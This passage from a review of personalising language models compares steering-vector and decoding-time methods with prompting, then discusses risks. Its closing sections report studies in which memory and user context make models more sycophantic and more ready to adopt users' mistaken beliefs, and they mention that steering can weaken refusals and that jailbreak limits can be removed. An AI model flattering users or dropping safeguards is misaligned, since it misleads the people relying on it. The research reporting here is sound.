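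The prompt baseline is unconvincing in some of these tests. In Chen and colleagues' study, giving the model five examples of an author's scholarly titles cut its score from 38.8 to 19.4. A drop this large suggests that the prompt was badly formatted or that the model couldn't use the examples. A developer who saw this result would fix the prompt before trying a vector. In Du and colleagues' study, however, examples clearly helped.

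FleetPilot's results are therefore more informative about steering, but its prompt also contains retrieved examples from the user's history, as does the prompt for every other method in that study except the model without personalisation. Compared with the best prompt that contains examples but no vector, FleetPilot scores 1.5 points higher on both headlines and abstracts. The study's third test, PersonalWAB, requires a model to choose the right web function for a user's request and fill in its settings. Examples alone raised accuracy from 60.2% to 84.2%, and adding the vectors raised it to 85.7%.

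By this report's test, this is a real gain on top of a reasonable prompt, but it is small. For 12-word headlines, 1.5 points of ROUGE-L correspond to one more matching word in every five or six headlines. Du and colleagues give no result for the vectors without the retrieved text, so it is unclear whether the vectors could replace that text. The vectors may mainly strengthen the text's effect, since each one measures how examples from the user change the activations.

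The results with short histories are more encouraging. With an average of about six past interactions per user, FleetPilot scored 22.4 on abstracts, compared with 23.1 with the full history and 21.5 for the prompt with examples from the full history. OPPU, a fine-tuning method that trains weights for each user, fell from 21.5 to 20.0, slightly below the model without personalisation. But ordinary persona vectors scored 22.6 without FleetPilot's matched contexts or retrieval by request, so these additions made little difference here.

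Du and colleagues also tested headlines from three later periods, using only earlier texts as history. FleetPilot came first on eight of the nine scores. This supports the claim that steering works well when tastes change, although new texts can be added to a prompt just as quickly.

To measure more than shared words, Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare each text with the user's history and the real answer, and rate its style, preferences, content, distinctiveness and overall fit from 1 to 5. GLASS averaged between 2.0 and 2.2, StyleVector between 1.9 and 2.0, and the model without personalisation about 1.1. The ranking supports steering, but even GLASS scored much closer to generic text than to a strong match with the user.

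Each new method also performed best in the study that introduced it. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, Fints, an earlier method from Du's group that also retrieves directions for each request, scored below StyleVector on three of the four tasks. An independent comparison that tuned every method equally carefully would be more reliable than any of these rankings.

### Style or copied phrases?

Another weakness of examples in a prompt is that the model may reuse their wording. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) asked models to rewrite a text in another author's style while keeping its meaning. A simple prompt to imitate the author scored well on automatic measures of style, but its output shared many words with the example. Tran and colleagues regard this as copying and leave these scores out of the ranking.

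The concern is reasonable, but some overlap is legitimate because habitual phrases are part of a person's style. A prompt could also tell the model not to reuse distinctive phrases. Tran and colleagues did test prompts that first describe the author's style in words. With these prompts, the model copied less but matched the style less closely, which supports the idea that people's writing habits are hard to put into words.

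A3S computes several steering directions from one example. For each aspect of style, a model rewrites the example with the opposite quality, for instance by replacing figurative language with literal language. A3S then subtracts the rewrite's activations from the original's to get the direction for that aspect. The aspects used in the main tests were figurative language, tone, perspective and structure.

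These directions had a large part in common but otherwise differed. If two of them are (4, 2) and (4, −2), their average is (4, 0), which keeps the common part and loses everything specific to either aspect. A3S instead gives more weight to large coordinates and to directions that are similar to the others, so less of the detail cancels out. However, every subtraction compares the author's original with a model's paraphrase, so the common part may include a general difference between human and machine writing as well as the author's style.

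A3S improved on steering methods that use a single direction, most consistently on short texts from Reddit and Twitter. On Qwen3-4B, it also scored best in all three tests on LUAR, one measure of authorship. Human annotators preferred its Reddit texts to those of TinyStyler, a model trained for this task, although TinyStyler did better on another automatic measure. These results are some evidence that using one vector per author loses useful detail.

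### Shared vectors with a personal strength

Many people differ along familiar lines, such as how much they want to spend, so a developer can compute one steering vector for each preference and let users set its strength. This method does not need a separate vector for each user, and it works for users with no history.

Bo and colleagues built steering vectors for preferences such as budget or luxury, touristy or hipster places, and activities for children or adults. GPT-4o wrote contrasting replies for each pair, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations to find the vector's direction. They tested the vectors on five open models, then built three chatbots, each with a different way of setting the steering strength.

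| Interface | How the user sets the strength |
|---|---|
| SELECT | The user moves a slider, for example from budget to luxury. |
| CALIBRATE | Before the conversation, the user chooses between pairs of replies written at different strengths. |
| LEARN | The program infers the strength from the user's messages and displays its current estimate. |

LEARN updates its estimate $d$ after each message:

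$$d_{t+1} = d_t + p\big(\text{dissatisfaction} \times \text{direction}\big)$$

A sentiment classifier measures the user's dissatisfaction, and a comparison with reference phrases determines the direction. The function $p$ converts the result to the model's range of steering strengths. If $p$ halves its input and a user complains about expensive suggestions with a dissatisfaction of 0.8, the strength moves by 0.4 towards "budget". If the classifier mistakes a complaint about slow service for one about prices, it changes the strength when it shouldn't.

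Fourteen people used all three interfaces and a chatbot they could control only by prompting. They planned a trip to Paris, looked for a present, and asked for recipes and restaurants. The steered chatbots matched the participants' underlying preferences better than the prompted one. No single interface suited everyone, because participants differed in how much they valued control, ease of use and transparency. A slider gives direct control, but "70% luxury" can mean different things to different people. With calibration, users don't have to choose a number, but they have to spend time on it before the conversation starts.

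The study is too small to measure modest differences in satisfaction, and matching a preference more closely does not guarantee a more satisfied user. Participants always used the prompted chatbot first, so practice may also have helped them with the steered ones. More importantly, the prompted chatbot's results depended on what participants thought to write. A slider could also insert a sentence like "This user strongly prefers cheap options" into the prompt. Comparing that version with the steered slider would show whether the benefit comes from steering or from the interface. *DIAL*'s results with numerical prompts suggest that steering might still have an advantage.

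The same approach could steer personality. Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. With one vector for each trait, five numbers would describe an assistant's character. Steering worked well for traits in Bas and Novak's comparison, though a short prompt did almost as well. The vectors can overlap, so increasing extraversion might also increase agreeableness. An introvert may well prefer a talkative assistant, so a user's own personality does not determine the right settings.

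### What can a vector remember?

Besides a user's style and general preferences, an assistant may need to remember specific details, such as their dog's name or that they can't stand jazz. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested whether steering vectors can store such details between conversations. Jumle pre-registered the study, fixing the claims and the rules for judging them before running the experiments.

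To store a remark, a program places it before an ordinary message, such as "I can't stand jazz music" before "I want to discover some new music". It records the activations over the tokens of that message, then repeats the run with a reference in place of the remark. The stored vector is the weighted average difference:

$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t\,\big(h_t^{\text{with}} - h_t^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and are larger where the model is less certain about the next token. In a later conversation without the remark, the program adds the vector at three late layers, but only if the topic is close enough to the original conversation's, much as in conditional steering.

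Jumle tested 41 remarks on Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B: 12 facts, 15 broad leanings such as being vegetarian, 8 dislikes, and 6 specific preferences or circumstances such as a favourite genre or a home country. The condition for adding the vector worked well, since about 98% of replies to unrelated requests were identical to those without memory, compared with 6% to 10% when the program always added the vector. The failures therefore come from what the vectors contain.

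The vectors almost completely failed to make the models use facts about the user properly. In Jumle's tests, at most 15% of steered replies from the smaller model and 12% from the larger one were coherent and used the correct value as a fact about the user, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt. Stronger steering made the models mention the fact without using it properly. At a strength of 2, one typical reply to a question about the dog's name began "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". The vectors also did not help the models answer yes/no questions about the facts.

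Steering worked somewhat better for broad leanings. The main score was 1 for a coherent reply that suited the user, −1 for a coherent one that went against their preference, and 0 for anything else. At a strength of 1, the vectors raised the average score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one. With the remark in the prompt, the gains were 0.72 and 0.81. At a strength of 2, the judge considered 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger one's incoherent, so the range of useful strengths was narrow.

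The claim about leanings failed its pre-registered test, which required clear gains at both strengths. But the result depends on the judge, and the original judge was stricter about coherence than the other capable ones. The claim passed under a majority vote of three judges from other model families, with gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at a strength of 2, but it failed under each of those judges alone.

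The effect was strong for early risers, vegans and vegetarians but absent for people with coeliac disease or lactose intolerance, who could become ill if they followed a wrong suggestion.

### Why facts disappear and dislikes reverse

Jumle explains these results by treating a stored vector as a fixed average. When a remark is in the prompt, attention uses it differently for each new question. Suppose its effect on the activations for a question $q$ is $c + g(q)$, where $c$ is the same for every question and $g(q)$ varies. Averaging over several messages keeps $c$ and largely cancels $g(q)$.

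Suppose a user mentions being vegetarian, and the first coordinate represents avoiding meat while the second represents a choice between a recipe and a restaurant. The remark might change the activations by (2, 1) for a question about cooking and by (2, −1) for one about eating out. The average, (2, 0), is still useful for both. A dog's name, however, matters only when the model has to refer to the dog. Averaging removes that condition and leaves little more than a push towards the word "Pepper", and the program then adds this push throughout the reply.

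A separate experiment supports the part about facts. Jumle gave small Qwen models two prompts identical except for a dog's name, then copied activations from one to the other. Copying them at the name switched the answer completely, while copying them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The models apparently look up a name at the place where it was stated, and an added vector provides no such place. Jumle presents the broader account as an interpretation that fits the results but isn't proven by them.

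The account also predicts that what the vector stores depends on the reference, which is subtracted from the user's remark. Suppose the first coordinate represents the topic of jazz and the second represents liking something. Models often represent negation weakly, so "I can't stand jazz" might be (3, −1), and "I'm a huge jazz fan" might be (3, 1). Subtracting the second remark from the first gives (0, −2), which contains only the dislike. The reference could instead be the average of similar remarks about disliking other genres, such as rock and pop. If that average is (0, −1), the result is (3, 0), which contains only jazz and so makes the model recommend jazz to someone who hates it.

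The experiments showed the same reversal. In this table, a positive number means that the replies moved away from the thing the user dislikes.

| What the program subtracted | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite remark | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| The average of similar dislikes | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| The same message without any remark | −0.25 | −0.31 |

When the reference was the average of similar dislikes, steering moved the replies in the wrong direction for every dislike on both models. For example, when a user who couldn't stand jazz asked for music to cook to, the 9B model suggested Miles Davis and Bill Evans. The test covered only seven or eight dislikes per model and used no human judges, but the effect had the same direction under every automated judge that passed a basic check.

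The personalisation methods could have the same problem. StyleVector subtracts neutral texts, and FleetPilot subtracts the effect of other people's histories. Neither subtracts the opposite of what the user said, so a history full of complaints about spicy food could make a model more likely to suggest spicy food. Testing how well a model matches an author's headlines would not reveal this mistake.

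Jumle wrote the opposite remarks by hand. In follow-up experiments, storing the topic separately from the like or dislike worked when it was already labelled as one or the other, but detecting this automatically remains an open problem. For now, it is safer to put a dislike, a medical condition or a name in the prompt, even if a vector sets the tone.

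## How can token probabilities be fitted to one user?

A personal steering vector loses facts because it stores a fixed average. Output-level methods can avoid this by keeping the user's information in the context as text and computing a new adjustment for every token, so a name or a dislike can affect the one word where it matters. The methods differ mainly in the information they use, which may be a written preference, a private history or a few choices between pairs of answers. As with personal vectors, the relevant baseline is an aligned model with the same information in its prompt.

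### A preference that the user writes down

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, train a single reward model for all users and give it a description of each user's preference. The reward model scores every candidate token on a set of features and turns the description into a weight for each feature. The reward is the weighted sum

$$R(p,s,a) = w_p^\top \phi(s,a)$$

where $p$ is the preference, $s$ the text so far, $a$ the candidate token, $\phi$ its features and $w_p$ the weights. PAD then adjusts the probabilities of an aligned model in the same way as the KL-regularised objective:

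$$\pi(a|s,p) \propto \pi_{\text{LM}}(a|s)\,e^{\beta R(p,s,a)}$$

Here $\beta$ multiplies the reward, so a larger value means stronger steering. Suppose the pharmacist and the worried parent ask the same question about a drug. Before steering, the model is equally likely to continue with "hypertension" or with "high", the first word of "high blood pressure", and "hypertension" scores two points higher on technical vocabulary. If technical vocabulary has a weight of 1 for the pharmacist and −1 for the parent, the probability of "hypertension" at $\beta = 1$ is 88% for the pharmacist and 12% for the parent.

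In training, the reward model first learns general features from pairs of better and worse answers, with the weights on those features held fixed. It then learns to turn preferences into weights, with the features frozen. A new user only has to describe their preferences. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible loss on an unfamiliar preference grows with the distance between its weights and the nearest ones from training. The proof assumes that every preference is a weighted sum of the same features, which may not hold for a conditional preference such as "be brief unless I ask about my health".

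In its main result, PAD outperforms methods that train the language model itself for different preferences. That comparison does not show how much PAD adds beyond writing the preference in the prompt.

Amulet requires no training at all. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, run an aligned model with and without the user's written preference in its prompt, and treat the choice of each token as a small online learning problem, in which an algorithm improves a decision over several rounds. The first distribution, $\pi_1$, comes from the prompted model. In round $t$, each token receives the reward

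$$u_t(a) = \alpha\big(\log \pi_t(a) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(a)\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ comes from the model without the preference. One KL penalty, with weight $\lambda$, limits the distance from $\pi_1$, and a second one limits the size of each update through a learning rate $\eta$. An exact formula gives the result of every update, so the extra rounds cost little.

The formula also shows that the rounds do something quite simple. Let $d = \log \pi_1 - \log \pi_{\text{base}}$ be the effect of the written preference. If $\log \pi_t$ equals $\log \pi_1 + c_t d$ (apart from a constant), the reward is $\alpha(1+c_t)d$, and the next distribution has the same form with

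$$c_{t+1} = \frac{\eta\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}(1+c_i) + c_t}{1 + t\lambda\eta}$$

For example, with $\alpha = 1$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\eta = 10$, $c$ is 0.48 after one update and 0.62 after two, and it gradually approaches 1. The value of $c$ doesn't depend on the token or the user, so with fixed settings Amulet gives the same result as the formula Dong and colleagues use to contrast two system prompts, and a developer could choose the strength $c$ directly. Any advantage over Linear Alignment, an earlier method that updates the logits using a similar difference, probably comes from a different strength.

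Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet on four aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions from four datasets. Amulet did best in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and preference, including all those for one model. The baselines rightly include the aligned model with the preference in its prompt. These percentages do not show how large the gains were.

### A history that stays on the user's device

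Putting a user's emails in a prompt means sending them to the company that runs the model. *CoSteer* (2026) describes a way to avoid this with a small aligned model on the user's own device. The small model computes its logits with and without the user's context, and the device adds the difference to the logits of a large model in the cloud. In its simplest version, the formula is

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(z_{\text{large}}(x) + \gamma\,[z_{\text{small}}(x,c) - z_{\text{small}}(x)]\big)$$

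where $x$ is the request, $c$ the private context and $\gamma$ the strength. This is the logit arithmetic of proxy-tuning, with the user's context in place of fine-tuning.

Suppose a user asks for a dinner suggestion, and messages on their phone show that they are vegetarian. The table uses a strength of 0.5.

| | "steak" | "salmon" | "lentils" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's logit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
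| Small model's logit without context | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Small model's logit with context | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Difference | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Combined logit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Probability before steering | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Probability after steering | 24% | 9% | 67% |

For each token, the cloud sends its logits to the device, which makes the adjustment, chooses a token and sends that token back. The request and the finished reply therefore leave the device, but the private context and the small model's logits stay on it. The reply can still reveal private information, since a provider that repeatedly sees lentils chosen over steak could guess that the user is vegetarian.

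The full version of CoSteer applies Amulet's kind of update 20 times per token. The same algebra shows that these updates only multiply the small model's difference by a constant strength, which is about 1.8 with the default settings and 0.48 after a single update. At 1.8, the probability of "lentils" in the example would exceed 99%. A single update with a larger strength should give the same text as the 20 rounds. Removing the part of the reward that makes the updates build on each other leaves a strength of about 0.5, and in one of the paper's tests doing so lowered ROUGE-L on abstracts from 23.6 to 21.8, which fits this reading.

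*CoSteer* compares its method with a large aligned model that has the same context in its prompt. The table shows average personalisation scores from GPT-4o on Cogenesis, a set of everyday writing tasks, such as emails, that each come with a user profile.

| Large and small model | Large, no context | Small, with context | CoSteer | Large, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 7.63 | 7.63 | 8.50 | 8.60 |
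| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B | 7.87 | 8.60 | 8.64 | 8.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | 7.13 | 7.52 | 7.73 | 8.44 |
| Qwen3 8B and 0.6B | 7.99 | 7.79 | 8.65 | 8.96 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 8.22 | 7.79 | 8.56 | 9.03 |

The prompted large model comes first in every row. The paper also reports three writing tasks from LongLaMP and four stated preferences (creative, verbose, concise and uplifting), which gives 15 measures for each pair of models. The prompted large model scored higher in 59 of the 75 comparisons. Nine of CoSteer's 16 wins came from the pair with a 7B model steering a 32B model. In that pair, the 7B model with context also beat the prompted 32B model on abstracts, so the small model was already good at that task.

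A user who is willing to share the context is therefore normally better off putting it in the prompt. For a user who is not, CoSteer had a higher personalisation score than either the large model without the context or the small model with it, for all five model pairs. For the Llama pair, however, CoSteer's overall quality score was lower, at 7.29 compared with 7.69 for either alternative. Steering with a very small model also did little to make answers match a stated preference. When Qwen3 0.6B steered the 8B model towards creative answers, a reward model's score rose only from 0.760 to 0.762, while putting the preference in the large model's prompt raised it to 0.890.

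Sometimes the cloud model isn't needed. On abstracts, amplifying the context's effect within the 1.5B model alone scored 25.6 ROUGE-L, compared with 23.6 for CoSteer with the 7B model. CoSteer did better on reviews (15.9 against 13.7).

On abstracts, irrelevant context lowered CoSteer's score slightly less than the prompted model's. When the context contained only examples from an unrelated task, CoSteer's ROUGE-1 fell from 43.0 to 39.6, about what the large model scored without context, while the prompted model's fell from 44.5 to 38.4. On reviews and topic writing, the prompted model still scored higher than CoSteer. The paper also describes a version that combines the two models' predictions byte by byte, so they don't need a shared vocabulary. With this version, a small Qwen model improved a Llama model's abstracts, but ROUGE-1 fell on reviews and topic writing.

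### Preferences inferred from a few choices

For users without a history, T-POP collects choices between pairs of answers while they use the model. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes it as a bandit method, which must balance questions that reveal more about the user against answers that use the preferences it has already learned. The user therefore has to keep comparing answers until the method has learned enough.

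Drift (Kim et al., 2025) works from choices the user has already made. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) use it as a baseline in *EXACT* and explain that it gives each user weights for attributes such as "formal", "concise" or "humor". A small model scores each attribute, and the weighted sum of these scores adjusts the large model's token probabilities.

EXACT uses a similar list of 42 attributes but selects a few of them for each past request. For a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it looks for the set $A$ that maximises

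$$\log \pi(y_w|x,A) - \log \pi(y_l|x,A)$$

where $\pi$ is the aligned model with the attributes added to its prompt. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers are −40 and −38 without attributes and −36 and −39 with "concise", the difference rises from −2 to 3, so "concise" helps to explain the choice. There are 11,480 possible sets of three attributes. EXACT instead adds one attribute at a time, always the one that increases the difference most, which takes only 123 evaluations. In a check on real data, this shortcut reached between 90% and 97% of the best possible value.

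For a new request, EXACT finds the most similar past request and adds its attributes to the prompt as an ordinary instruction, such as "Attributes: Direct, Concise, Analytic". EXACT uses token probabilities to choose these attributes but doesn't alter the probabilities while the model writes, so any gain is evidence for a better prompt rather than for steering.

Retrieving attributes for each request allows for preferences that change with the topic. One user in the data chose numbered steps for a lasagne recipe but flowing prose for advice on last-minute studying. When Yu and colleagues used a single set of attributes per user, accuracy fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. This supports matching attributes to the topic, although a single choice can also depend on a factual error or a passing mood, which would look like a change of preference.

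The main test measures how often each method correctly predicts which of two answers a real person chose. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The data come from PRISM, a collection of people's choices between model answers, and from an earlier collection of choices between summaries.

| Data and model | History in the prompt | Drift | Reward model trained per user | EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
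| PRISM, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 59.0% | 54.8% | 66.6% |
| PRISM, Gemma 2 9B | 59.3% | 61.3% | 58.9% | 65.9% |
| PRISM, Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.8% | 56.2% | 49.6% | 66.4% |
| Summaries, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 58.7% | 54.2% | 65.1% |
| Summaries, Gemma 2 9B | 63.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.0% | 55.6% | 60.8% | 60.3% |

The first column shows an aligned model with the user's earlier choices in its prompt, so the comparison is fair in principle. Drift, the one method here that changes token probabilities, beats this prompt by only one or two points in five rows and loses to it by five points in the remaining row. EXACT beats the prompt in all six rows. A few attribute words seem to help the model more than a long list of raw choices, and a user could also write those words directly.

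The samples are small, however. Each PRISM test used ten users with about four test choices each, so one choice moves the average by 2.5 points. Three repetitions with different users give roughly 120 choices and a margin of error of about nine points. The reported variation between repetitions is about one point or less, but chance alone would normally produce seven or eight points, so the reported variation does not reliably measure the uncertainty.

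Yu and colleagues also had Google's Gemini-3-Flash judge new summaries. EXACT won 72% to 78% of comparisons against a model with no information about the user, and Drift won 66% to 69%. These results don't show that either method beats a personalised prompt.

### Choosing among candidates with the user's history

Best-of-N can also personalise an answer, if there is a way to identify the candidate that sounds most like the user. Ma and colleagues argue that an aligned model with the user's history in its prompt often already produces a suitable candidate, and that the hard part is finding it. They showed this by picking the candidate with the highest ROUGE-L score against the text the user actually wrote. The score kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but selecting with ordinary reward models achieved only a small part of this improvement.

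That experiment exaggerates what any real method could achieve, because it uses the correct answer to choose among the candidates. If ROUGE-L averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of 16 candidates will average almost 29 even if the differences between them are random. A headline may score well because it happens to mention the same event as the author's headline, which no profile could have predicted.

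Their own method is a small neural network with between 1 and 30 million parameters. It takes three vectors from the language model's last layer, one each for the request $x$, the user's history $u$ and the candidate answer $y$, and predicts a score:

$$r_u(x,y) = f(h_x, h_u, h_y)$$

To train the network, Ma and colleagues generate many candidates for past requests and label each with its ROUGE-L score against the user's own text. The candidates are fluent and on topic, so the network has to learn what makes a text more like the user's own. One network serves all users of a dataset, and adding a new user requires only that user's history.

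The network can also steer a single answer as the model writes it. When the model is uncertain about the next token, the program computes how the last hidden vector would have to change to raise the score, and converts this change into logits:

$$z' = z + \alpha\, W\, \nabla_h r_u$$

Here $z$ is the vector of original logits and $W$ is the matrix that turns the last hidden vector into logits. The strength $\alpha$ grows with the model's uncertainty. This method recovers part of the improvement from choosing among complete answers, but most of that improvement still requires generating many candidates.

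The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on nine datasets covering short texts, long answers to personal questions and explanations of recommendations. On every dataset, the small network chose better candidates than four general reward models with about 8 billion parameters each, and it recovered most of the gain from fine-tuning the best of them for the task. The generator's prompt already includes the user's history, so any gain over a single answer is beyond what the personalised prompt achieves alone. However, the evaluation still relies on word overlap. Ma and colleagues check their results with BLEU, a score the network was not trained on, but BLEU also counts shared words and phrases.

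### What an AI judge or a simulated user can miss

Many of these results depend on a model that scores how well a text suits someone. In its tests of stated preferences, *CoSteer* uses a reward model to measure how well an answer fits a word such as "creative". Amplifying the effect of that word can lead to reward over-optimisation, where an answer scores higher but annoys a real user, for example by using metaphors in every sentence.

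A judge that reads the user's history can make the same mistakes as the method it evaluates. Gemini judged replies using the same past choices from which EXACT selected its attributes. If a user rejected three long answers because they contained errors, both EXACT and Gemini could infer that the user likes short answers. Gemini would then reward short replies that the user finds unhelpful.

Simulated users make the task easier still. A language model plays a person, usually from a written profile, and makes the choices or judges the answers. Its preferences are already in words, and it is likely to follow them more consistently than a person would. Suppose a method identifies the right preference 90% of the time. It agrees with 90% of the choices made by a simulated user who always follows the profile. If a real person follows the same preference in only 80% of choices, the method agrees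 with 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of that person's choices. Real people also change their minds after seeing an answer, which a fixed profile does not capture.

EXACT's prediction test avoids this problem by using real people's choices, but those people chose between existing answers rather than replies written for them. In a small test in *CoSteer*, five doctoral students rated new texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality and personalisation. The texts covered ten items from each of the three LongLaMP tasks.

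| Task | Measure | Large model, no context | CoSteer | Large model, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | Quality | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.45 |
| Abstracts | Personalisation | 3.80 | 3.90 | 4.00 |
| Reviews | Quality | 4.15 | 3.90 | 4.30 |
| Reviews | Personalisation | 3.40 | 3.80 | 4.05 |
| Topic writing | Quality | 3.95 | 4.10 | 4.15 |
| Topic writing | Personalisation | 3.55 | 4.15 | 4.25 |

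The raters found CoSteer's texts more personal than those of the large model without context, most clearly in topic writing. However, they rated CoSteer's reviews worse overall, which would not have been visible from a personalisation score alone. The large model with the user's context in its prompt ranked first on all six measures. With only 30 items, the smaller differences could be due to chance, and the raters were judging how well a text suited someone else.

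## What can go wrong when a model is steered toward each user?

In tests of personalisation so far, a closer match to the user counts as a success. Whether a close match is desirable depends on what the developer personalises. Personalising style changes a reply's length, vocabulary or tone, and a mistake usually leads to nothing much worse than an awkward email. Personalising recommendations changes what the model suggests, so a mistake can waste the user's money or harm their health. Personalising values changes what the model treats as fair, offensive or wrong, which can also affect people who never chose the settings. The case for limits is therefore stronger for recommendations than for style, and strongest for values. The three are hard to separate in practice, because even a warmer tone can make a model less accurate.

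### How much do people disagree?

PRISM, the dataset behind some of EXACT's tests, shows how far preferences differ. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, participants rated how important various qualities were to them in a language model. They then held conversations on topics of their choice and scored the opening replies from up to four of 21 models.

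Most participants wanted factual, fluent and helpful replies, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values. Ratings for this averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, compared with 14 to 16 for the other three qualities.

No model suited everyone. When people in the US sample saw the most popular model's reply beside those of three random competitors, they chose it 45% of the time. That is above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another reply more often than not. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small groups choose one model for the whole population. Non-white participants were worse off when only white participants chose than when a representative group of the same size did.

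Some of this disagreement reflects reactions to length, formatting and refusals rather than values, and the same person might choose differently on another day. The instructions asked participants for conversations about values or controversial subjects as well as ordinary ones, so PRISM probably contains more disagreement than everyday use does. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers.

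### Who should set the limits?

Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and Hale argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024 that developers should personalise models within bounds. An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), proposes a three-tier policy framework in which governments set limits for everyone, organisations add rules for their own models, and users decide the rest. The framework gives people a say that training on pooled feedback cannot, while ruling out uses that society considers unacceptable.

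Users should not decide everything about how a model behaves, mainly because their preferences can harm themselves or others. Kirk and colleagues give the example of people who want human-like models despite evidence of harm to users. A user might also want help with harassing someone. A model that adopts each user's politics may also show people fewer opposing views.

The counterargument is that any default reflects the values of whoever chose it. PRISM supports this objection, since the choice of raters changed which people the model served well. Limits have the same problem, because someone has to choose them too. A ban on helping with violence is easy to defend to people with very different views, but a rule that the model must stay neutral on abortion is harder to defend because some users will see neutrality itself as a political position. Narrow limits with wide freedom inside them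 therefore answer much of the objection, but they do not settle who should decide the contested cases.

Steering also makes limits harder to enforce. Even a vector for a harmless trait can weaken refusals, so a provider has to test its limits with the personal vector applied. Activation capping made jailbreaks less effective and could serve as a fixed limit inside the model, but Lu and colleagues did not combine it with personal vectors. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove the cap.

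### A student test of personal toxicity settings

*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* (Diaconescu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, tested steering a model to match how much toxicity each PRISM participant accepted in a reply. This preference is closer to values than to style.

Diaconescu first computed a single vector for everyone, a difference in means from 200 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and added it to seven middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B. An automatic tool scored the new replies for toxicity, profanity and attacks on identity. The error was the average gap between these scores and those of the reply the participant had preferred, so a reply added to the error whether it was milder or more toxic than the preferred one.

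Across 100 prompts, steering at a strength of 0.6 reduced the error by 24%, from 0.0215 to 0.0164, but the original error was tiny on a scale from 0 to 1. This was the only result that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. At a strength of 2, the text broke down into repetition.

To personalise the steering, Diaconescu computed separate vectors for toxicity, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, then combined them with different weights for each participant. One method based the weights on how much the participant had disliked replies with each property. The other learned them from the participant's choices. Diaconescu tested whether steering raised the probability of the preferred reply more than that of the rejected one.

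| Vector | Cases in which steering favoured the preferred reply |
|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 54.3% |
| Personal, from dislikes | 59.9% |
| Personal, from choices | 55.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. With only 197 cases, the differences between the three vectors are within sampling error, so the thesis does not show that a personal vector works better than a shared one. It also doesn't compare the vectors with a simple prompt, such as a sentence telling the model that the user doesn't mind blunt language.

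One failure shows why toxicity is a weak target for steering. A participant wrote that assisted suicide should be illegal and preferred a reply that engaged with the argument. Steering made the model hedge instead, which moved the toxicity score of its reply further from that of the preferred one.

### Does knowing the user make a model more flattering?

The best evidence on flattery comes from prompts that contain information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 US students who used a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. It then tested five models by asking them for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts in an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o labelled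 the replies, and its labels matched the majority of three human annotators in 81.5% of a sample.

The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile distilled from that history. The last two columns give regression estimates of the change, in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
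|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of its larger effect. Long context alone also raised the rate for some models, with unrelated synthetic conversations adding 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini.

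Memory systems can also make a model repeat a user's mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the AI company Writer, tested this with simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception or a questionable moral rule. The researchers then asked the model a related question and counted how often it switched from the correct answer to the one the user's belief suggested. With the full conversation in the prompt, GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of moral questions. With short notes extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system, it switched on 41.2%. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%.

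Bensal and colleagues attribute much of this to the extraction step, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. They tested several remedies on Mem0. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions lowered the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly reduced the model's recall of facts about the user. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation slightly improved recall and lowered the rate to 12.8%, still about twice the rate with the full conversation.

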